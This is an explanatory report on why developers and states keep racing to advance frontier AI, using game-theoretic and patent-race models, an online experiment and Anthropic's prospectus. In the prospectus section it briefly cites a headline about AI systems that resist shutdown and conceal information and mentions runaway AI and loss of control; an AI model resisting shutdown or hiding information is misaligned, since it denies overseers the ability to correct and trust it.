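# Why competitive AI capability races persist between developers and between states

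## What is an AI capability race, and why is it puzzling that it persists?

In an AI capability race, AI developers, or the states behind them, each try to reach a higher level of capability before the others do. Capability means what an AI system can do, which researchers measure by the tasks it completes. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached. A developer races when it advances capability as fast as it can, whatever its rivals do. It paces itself when it goes slower than it could so that safety work can keep up.

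A capability race differs from ordinary product competition because the reward depends on rank and moving faster creates risks that others share. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which firms, laboratories or states gain from being first, and the same incentive pushes them to accept more risk. Much of what AI companies do fits neither part of that description. In October 2026 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a model that it says costs about 75 per cent less to run than an earlier version. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* counted the release among the signs that the industry was not pausing. The release is weak evidence of a race, because although a cheaper model may take customers from a rival, the rival can respond with a cheaper model of its own, and neither company has to build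 a more capable model than those that already exist.

The economist Gan (2026) builds this distinction into a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each laboratory divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan leaves customer services out of the laboratories' payoffs to isolate the incentive to arrive earlier.

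A capability race also differs from an arms race in deployed weapons because the danger can begin during development, whereas missiles do most of their harm when fired. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan counts both the danger of having a model in use and the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. On either account, a company well behind the frontier is still exposed to the danger the leader creates.

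### Who is racing in late 2026

Few organisations can afford to take part. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the chief executive of OpenAI has projected that a single training run for a future frontier model could require $100 billion. The American contenders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as did the chip maker Nvidia. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it does not address the pace of development. Their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain) with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from the American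 debate over a moratorium.

Governments back AI companies but differ in how much they direct them. Private companies make the most consequential decisions outside China's state-directed laboratories, according to Chatham House. The American government nonetheless describes AI development as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

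In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little evidence of this in its public conduct, and they suspect parts of the American technology industry of exaggerating the threat. They also note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which hardly looks like consistent racing by the United States. Still, a state that is not racing now may start if it comes to believe that its rival is.

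"Race" is a loose term. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition of it, and its editors cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five races between the United States and China alone. The puzzle described below is most pronounced in the race for the frontier.

### The missing deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe the puzzle for weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A state arms to strengthen its bargaining position in a dispute, but the two sides could in principle negotiate the settlement that arming would have produced and keep the money. The world's militaries cost $2.7 trillion in 2016. The puzzle is why states keep spending this money when there are agreements that would leave both sides strictly better off.

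The same reasoning applies to capability. Suppose one laboratory is ahead of another and both agree to advance at half speed. The leader still leads, the follower's position is no worse, and both have more time to find out whether their systems are safe.

Gan models how much laboratories could gain from such a deal during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common binding rule, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 per cent. Because all three slow down together, each keeps the same chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan chooses the rule that is best for the laboratories, ignoring consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so the companies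 would have reason to want it out of self-interest alone.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The comparison with weapons is also imperfect. Money spent on missiles buys nothing that people can otherwise use, while much of the money spent on AI goes into services that customers pay for, and a slower pace would delay better ones. The case for a deal therefore rests more on the risk than on the expense, and someone who thinks the risk is tiny won't find the race puzzling. The puzzle is why people who think the risk is serious keep racing. They include several heads of leading companies who said in 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace.

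### Best replies and equilibria

Game theory can describe what goes wrong. Each player chooses a strategy, and a player's best reply is the strategy that leaves it best off given the other's strategy. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player is already playing a best reply, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different cafés but would rather be together than apart. In this version, the friends are Ann, who prefers café A, and Ben, who prefers café B. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first, and the numbers here and in the later tables are invented.

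| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann goes to B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Ben goes to B, Ann's best reply is to go there too, even though she prefers A, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium. Ann can use the theory to identify these stable outcomes, but not to predict where Ben will go.

Suppose two AI companies can each either race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, their odds of coming first are the same as if both had held back, but each has spent a great deal of money, so each gets 2. If only one races, it takes the prize, worth 4, and its rival gets 1.

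| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 2, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both held back. Better information would not help here, because a company would race even if it knew for certain that its rival would hold back.

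The table leaves out the shared risk. Suppose that whenever anyone races, both companies suffer an expected loss of 2, because a catastrophe at the frontier would ruin the laggard along with the leader. Subtract 2 from every payoff except those for mutual restraint:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better to hold back if B does (3 against 2), but it still does better to race if B races (0 against −1). This game, called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, has two equilibria, and both companies prefer the one in which neither races. Doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2*p*, so A should hold back only if *p* is above one half.

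More generally, if the expected loss is *L*, A should hold back when *p* exceeds 1/*L*. If the loss is 4, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 25% likely to do the same. If the loss is below 1, A should race even if it is certain B will hold back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Much of the disagreement over which game describes AI is therefore about how large the shared loss is compared with the gain from racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find the same division in a fuller model, where two firms decide when to stop advancing. Each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does when the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) place the race between states in the second category. They argue that an AI powerful enough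 to give its owner a decisive military advantage would also be powerful enough to provoke a war over its development, and ruinous if its makers lost control of it. They add that each side needs less confidence that the other will hold back as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing, which matches the 1/*L* rule.

In the third table, a company never gains by holding back alone, because the risk remains as long as anyone races. That would change if a second racer added enough danger of its own. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which each of two states would pause whatever the other did, provided that they consider losing control bad enough.

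### A stockpile and a growing capability

The four-cell table of a prisoner's dilemma leaves out time. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, similarly objects that prisoner's dilemma models of arms races omit the accumulation of weapons and the option of using them. In his own model, two equally matched states can each build one unit of arms per period, the units accumulate, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many as the defender. If the states are patient enough and value conquest enough relative to the cost of building, both build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. They stop at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, each state builds one unit. At two-to-one each builds two, and at 1.1-to-one each builds eleven. The race continues forever only if the slightest advantage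 is enough to win.

This race ends without a treaty because cheating matters less as stocks grow. One extra missile doubles a stock of one but adds only nine per cent to a stock of eleven.

A head start in AI may matter more late in a race than early on. In Gan's model, better AI speeds up AI research, so the first half of the gain in capability takes 15 of the 18 months and the second half takes three. A month's lead near the end therefore yields about five times as much progress, on average, as a month's lead near the beginning. Gan assumes this acceleration rather than measuring it. If the assumption is roughly right, there is no level of capability at which both sides can stop worrying about a last-minute sprint.

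An AI race is also harder to freeze than a naval one. A navy that builds nothing for a year still has the same ships at the end. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, whether or not a laboratory is using it for research. On his assumptions, a laboratory that pauses for a year resumes from the level where it stopped, but with four times the compute, and advances twice as fast. Unlike battleships, the laboratory's methods may also spread to others during the pause, through publication or espionage.

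AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Coe and Vaynman report that the most successful attempt at arms control among the great powers between the world wars covered only the construction of capital ships, which each side could check by spying, without inspections. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Katzke and Futerman argue that nobody could hide the massive data centres that a superintelligence project would need, at least with current methods. But counting data centres measures only inputs, not what an unreleased model can do.

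### Where explanations of the missing deal begin

One family of explanations starts from the gain from being first, which the tables show as the payoff to racing alone. The larger this gain is, the larger the shared loss must be before restraint becomes a best reply. Chatham House describes the prize between states as an advantage that no rival could match, which would make the gain very large. A racer also bears only part of the risk it creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A company deciding how fast to go therefore weighs a smaller loss than the one it imposes on everyone together.

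Another family of explanations starts from uncertainty about how far the rival has got, how much it fears a catastrophe, and how much it would endure rather than fall behind. The *p* in the trust dilemma represents this uncertainty. Coe and Vaynman argue that this explanation is incomplete, at least for weapons. A state can admit inspectors to convince its rival that it is showing restraint, so fear of secret cheating can't explain a race unless we also know why states keep inspectors out. For AI, Chatham House offers part of an answer, which is that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that define a trained model.

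The remaining family of explanations concerns what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which rivals cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. Two rivals might know everything about each other and agree that a slower pace is better for both, yet still fail to make a deal because each can foresee a time when the other will have good reason to break it and nothing will prevent that. Such a situation has more chances to arise with a capability that keeps growing than with a fixed stock of weapons.

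## Why do companies keep speeding up when they say they would rather slow down?

Economists studied this problem in patent races before anyone applied their analysis to AI. In a patent race, several firms pay for research into the same invention, and only the first to succeed can patent it. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both spend 5, each wins half the time and gains 45 on average after costs. But if one firm spends 5, the other does best by spending about 17, which raises its chance of winning to 77 per cent and its average gain to 60. The first firm then has reason to spend more too. They reach an equilibrium only when both spend 25. Each still wins half the time, but its average gain has fallen from 45 to 25.

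*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which nobody knows when the discovery will come, but spending more makes it likely to come sooner. Each firm spends more than a single owner of all the firms would choose, because it ignores the damage it does to its rivals' prospects. Adding a firm makes each of the others spend less, yet the invention arrives sooner on average. The public benefits from getting an ordinary invention earlier, but if haste makes a catastrophe more likely, the earlier date also does harm.

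How hard firms race also depends on the gap between them. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a multi-step race between two firms that can see each other's position. In the model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together. A distant follower eases off because it would need a run of luck to catch up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) finds that a follower may give up at once unless it has a chance of leapfrogging the leader.

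On this reasoning, frontier AI should produce a hard race, because few of the competitors are far enough behind to give up. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held a market lead for long, and the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race that can end in disaster, whereas a patent race only wastes money. Several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more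 skill matters compared with risk-taking.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins safely when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is more skilled than the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping to just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity,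 that level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead, it rises to 0.5 if enmity falls to 0.4, and the leader can take every precaution if enmity is 0.2 or lower.

The teams may know less than this. If each team knows only its own skill *c*, it chooses safety *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of teams. If no team knows even its own skill, each chooses *μ*/(*ne*). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2.

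| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and extra teams usually make a race more dangerous because more rivals are willing to cut corners to win. But an extra team can make the race safer when teams know their own skill and barely mind losing. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win, which can outweigh the effect of the extra competition.

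Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising conclusion is that knowledge can increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close can take few precautions without losing its lead. But knowledge can also reduce the danger, because the leader often discovers that it is comfortably ahead. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56 per cent when teams know only their own skill to 42 per cent when they know each other's. Whether companies should reveal their progress to each other therefore depends on how close they are and how much they mind losing, which have to be estimated outside the model.

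### What one more month is worth to a laboratory

In that model a team gets ahead by neglecting safety. A company can also increase the danger by going faster while its safety work stays the same, and Gan models this choice. Each laboratory picks one share of its compute for capability research and keeps it for the whole period. At full speed, it puts 50 per cent into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. The safety share is 5 per cent at every speed.

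Delay gives safety researchers more time, and a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But delay also adds to the hazard by keeping each dangerous model in use for longer before the period ends. At full speed the first effect is larger, so if all three laboratories took one more month, they would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by 0.083, or 8.3 per cent in Gan's units. These units are not percentage points of probability. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

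The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of what they jointly stand to gain. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning it. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

Suppose one laboratory considers delaying by a month alone. Only a third of the hazard comes from its research, so it would remove a third of 8.3 per cent, or about 2.75 per cent. It would also lose 0.25 per cent of the value of its stake by receiving it a month later, and 2.5 per cent through a lower chance of winning the prize. These losses equal the gain, so the laboratory has no reason to slow down. Its delay would also have made each of its two rivals safer by 2.75 per cent, but it doesn't count this benefit to them, which is called the hazard externality.

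Under a common rule, all three laboratories delay together, which removes the full 8.3 per cent of hazard without changing anyone's chance of winning. They lose only the 0.25 per cent from waiting. They would want to keep slowing down until the benefit of another month of delay fell to 0.25 per cent. That happens when capability research takes just 0.06 per cent of their compute, so the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe is then 5.8 per cent. The lower figure of 4.1 per cent also requires every laboratory to put a quarter of its compute into safety. A rule this strict would nearly stop capability research. If the rule could delay completion by at most 12 months, the probability would fall only to 47 per cent.

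### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

Gan divides the pressure on a racing laboratory into three parts. The laboratory would accept another month of delay only in return for an 8.3 per cent reduction in the industry's hazard. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that figure, the hazard externality for 0.5, and discounting (valuing later rewards less) for 0.25.

The contest looks like almost the whole explanation here, but the share of the risk Gan attributes to it depends on whether he removes it or the externality first, because the two reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including its chance of winning the prize.

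If a lottery awards the prize, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. It falls to about 6 per cent if each laboratory also counts all the danger its own research adds. Removing the contest first therefore accounts for 91 per cent of the total reduction. If the laboratories instead start by counting that danger while still competing for the prize, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Gan repeats the exercise for a world where racing carries a 25 per cent risk.

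| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On average, the contest matters more than the externality at the higher level of risk, and less at the lower level. In this model, a policy that addressed only one of them could still slow the race a great deal, because companies race at full speed only when both are present.

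In Gan's model, laboratories put more of their compute into capability research as their number grows. The share is 11 per cent with two laboratories, 50 per cent with three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, with four. In Loury's model, by contrast, each firm reduces its effort as rivals enter. One reason for the difference is that Gan divides the same total hazard among more laboratories, so each takes less of it into account. If each laboratory adds a fixed hazard of its own, the share of compute going to capability research can fall as laboratories enter, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) hold the industry's total resources fixed in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. By Gan's account, they find that splitting those resources among more competitors shifts them towards speed.

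One company's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals could even respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. More safety work wouldn't end the race either. If every laboratory had to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety, they would raise their research shares to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 per cent.

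In the model, laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every capability finding immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so speed would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each would weigh the full danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and their foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result mainly shows that secrecy is part of the reason laboratories benefit from speed.

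These numbers depend heavily on judgments. The 75 per cent risk, the 18 months and the effect of a pause all come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose a 50 per cent research share. The contest accounts for whatever pressure discounting and the externality do not, so its large share depends partly on the assumed speed. It also depends on a discount rate of only 3 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, which is plausible for a risky technology company, discounting and the externality would account for 3.75 of the 8.3 points instead of 0.75.

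In the model, no strength of contest makes a 50 per cent research share an equilibrium if the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same is true if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the externality alone would then push laboratories past 50 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, below that threshold, although those estimates don't assume a race at full speed. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, checking the output himself. The paper is better evidence about how the forces interact than about the size of either one.

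### What people do when they fall behind

Patent-race theory predicts that a company far behind its rivals will ease off, but many people worry that an AI company in that position would cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more right away. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

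A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn an average of 61 when the maximum was 10 per cent, but only 27 when it was 60 per cent. Only the groups with higher maximums therefore faced a dilemma in which both players would be better off if they both chose Safe.

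The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. Players took about as many risks at a maximum of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The results about racing come from exploratory analysis afterwards. The clearest is that players imitated each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

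The effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were somewhat more likely than laggards to choose it again. The data therefore provide little evidence that laggards take more risks overall. The rules also encouraged laggards to take risks, because setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so those who expected to lose had little reason to fear one.

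An experiment with online participants can show that people match a rival's risky move even without pressure from shareholders or a government, but not how strongly a company would react. In a company, the managers, lawyers and engineers who make the decision have months to think and can lose far more than the payment for an online task. The players also endangered only themselves, so the experiment does not test the hazard externality, which is the risk a developer imposes on others.

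### The prize that companies actually face

The best recent evidence about the prize comes from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. A company must file a prospectus before it first sells shares to the public. This one covers only Anthropic, and lawyers write such documents to protect the company from lawsuits, but it gives figures that AI companies usually keep private.

Anthropic's revenue is growing fast and depends on new models. The company took in about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers can also leave easily. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både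 risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract.

The 80 per cent figure doesn't show that Anthropic would lose most of its sales if it stopped releasing models. Customers move to the newest model when there is one, but they might well keep paying for the old one if no rival offered anything better. Sales depend on how capable Anthropic's models are compared with competitors'. There is suggestive evidence for this in Anthropic's quarterly growth, which fell from 145 to 45 per cent in the third quarter. The main reason, according to thezvi, was that its models were weaker than OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally low in those months.

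Large fixed costs make losing customers more dangerous. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, by Yeni Şafak's calculation. It must pay whether or not customers come. A company in this position has a reason to stay near the frontier even if it expects to gain little from winning outright. Gan's prize for a single winner does not account for this reason.

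Investors probably exert less direct pressure than the sums involved suggest. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi notes, so outside shareholders can't outvote them to make it go faster. Investors can still refuse to buy new shares or lend more money, which would matter if the company needed far more compute. David Hsu, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

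Anthropic acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, The Indian Express reports. In a sample week in July 2026, 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September, said that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. This is one former employee's judgment, and it doesn't show whether a laboratory that slowed down would lose researchers or attract more.

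Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". It also discloses that it delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve security. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company warns that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures.

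None of these warnings quantifies the loss. The nearest thing to a figure is an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, he wrote that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Investors' reactions don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on 30 November, when it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, but index funds had to buy the stock that day.

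### The harm a company doesn't pay for

The prospectus also contains evidence of the hazard externality. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also admits the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so any damage beyond its assets and insurance falls on other people.

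One argument that speed and safety conflict less than they seem to is that customers may pay for safety. Anthropic says it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems, though it also calls the returns on its safety spending unclear, according to Business Today's *Resist shutdown, conceal info*. Customers have good reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, but much less reason to pay extra to protect everyone else from a catastrophe, so the market may reward only the first kind of safety.

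The other argument is that safety research needs powerful models. Anthropic takes this position in its draft prospectus, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. If Anthropic is right, a pause would help safety less than Gan calculates, since he assumes that a month of safety research produces as much knowledge with weak models as with strong ones. But a company could act on this argument without advancing as fast as possible, by building a somewhat stronger model and then spending a long time using it for safety research.

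### Do the companies mean it?

Companies may also exaggerate how much they want to slow down. Ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company said his call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the industry's warnings might be marketing ahead of share sales.

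Anthropic has said that it won't hold back alone. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that commitments by one company made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic never has to keep a pledge to slow down only if every rival does. That is a fair complaint about what the offer proves, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer that a company in a trust dilemma would make sincerely, while planning to break it.

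When one company gives something up to slow down, that is better evidence, but even that can serve its own interest. Anthropic delayed training partly to protect its model weights from theft, and a company that wants to keep its lead needs that protection whether or not it fears a catastrophe. Dagens PS also reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, but a release that went badly could have driven away customers and brought in regulators. Companies do slow down alone when they expect to bear enough of the damage themselves. The models in this section predict that companies will show too little restraint when most of the damage would fall on others.

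## When can rival companies slow down together?

The laboratories in Gan's model can't react to each other, but real companies watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this and finds conditions in which both hold back without a contract or a law.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions are ready to handle, and it rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of catastrophe, which would permanently end their profits, and that risk may grow with the distance from the threshold. The risk comes from capability that already exists, so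 firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until the threshold catches up.

Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. A firm's own progress has the larger effect, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms care only about these profits. A firm that also cared about harm to the public would be more willing to slow down.

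### How the level of risk changes the game

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens, while a pacing firm adjusts its speed to its position. If two pacing firms are level, they move up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as safety does. A pacing firm that is behind races until it catches up. One that is ahead may race a little further, but then it waits for its rival or for safety to catch up.

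An example with invented numbers shows when two firms are better off pacing than racing. Suppose a firm's own racing raises its profit at a rate of 20 per cent a year and its rival's racing lowers it at a rate of 10 per cent. If both race, each firm's profit grows at 10 per cent a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, so if both pace, profit grows at 5 per cent. Both firms discount future profit at 15 per cent a year. Pacing together is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, times a firm's current annual profit. Racing together is worth 1/(0.05 + *λ*) times current annual profit, where *λ* is a constant hazard of catastrophe that applies whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Both firms are therefore better off pacing once *λ* exceeds 0.05, which is roughly a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe a year.

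Whether rival companies slow down together also depends on what one firm gains by racing while the other slows down. Suppose the hazard is 0.07 and one firm has a small lead, so it alone sets the frontier. If the leader slows its progress to match that of safety, it escapes the hazard while it stays ahead, but gives up half of the growth that its own progress brings, or 0.10 a year. If its rival will race regardless, the leader does better to race too. If its rival would also slow down, the rival's slower progress reduces the leader's loss to 0.05, and the leader is better off slowing down.

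Once the hazard exceeds 0.10, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never will. The example therefore has three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | Racing together is worth | Pacing together is worth | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 0.07 | 8.3 | 10 | Either |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

In general, the boundaries are at (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and *g* is the speed at which safety advances. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

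At a hazard of 0.07, the firms are in a trust dilemma. Both would earn more if both paced, but a leader whose rival always races earns more by racing too. The difference can be small. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, such a leader would earn 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up, a difference of 1.5 per cent.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety work advanced at 0.8 of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall to 0.02 and 0.04, because racing would add little to what the firms could already do safely. But the model holds the speed of safety work fixed. If Anthropic is right that safety researchers need to study stronger AI models, firms that slow down would also slow safety work, and pacing would be worth less than the table shows.

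### The threat behind the restraint

In this model, companies can pace without trusting each other's intentions. Suppose each firm paces as long as the other has always done so, and races forever if the other ever speeds up. At a hazard of 0.07, a firm that breaks away gains no lead, because its rival responds at once, and the value of its future falls from 10 to 8.3. The threat to race forever is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

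A permanent race is a drastic punishment, and one false alarm could start it. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see each other's capability perfectly, so they can't have false alarms. The pacing strategy is also more forgiving than the threat of a permanent race. If one firm moves slightly ahead, it waits for its rival to catch up, and then both return to pacing.

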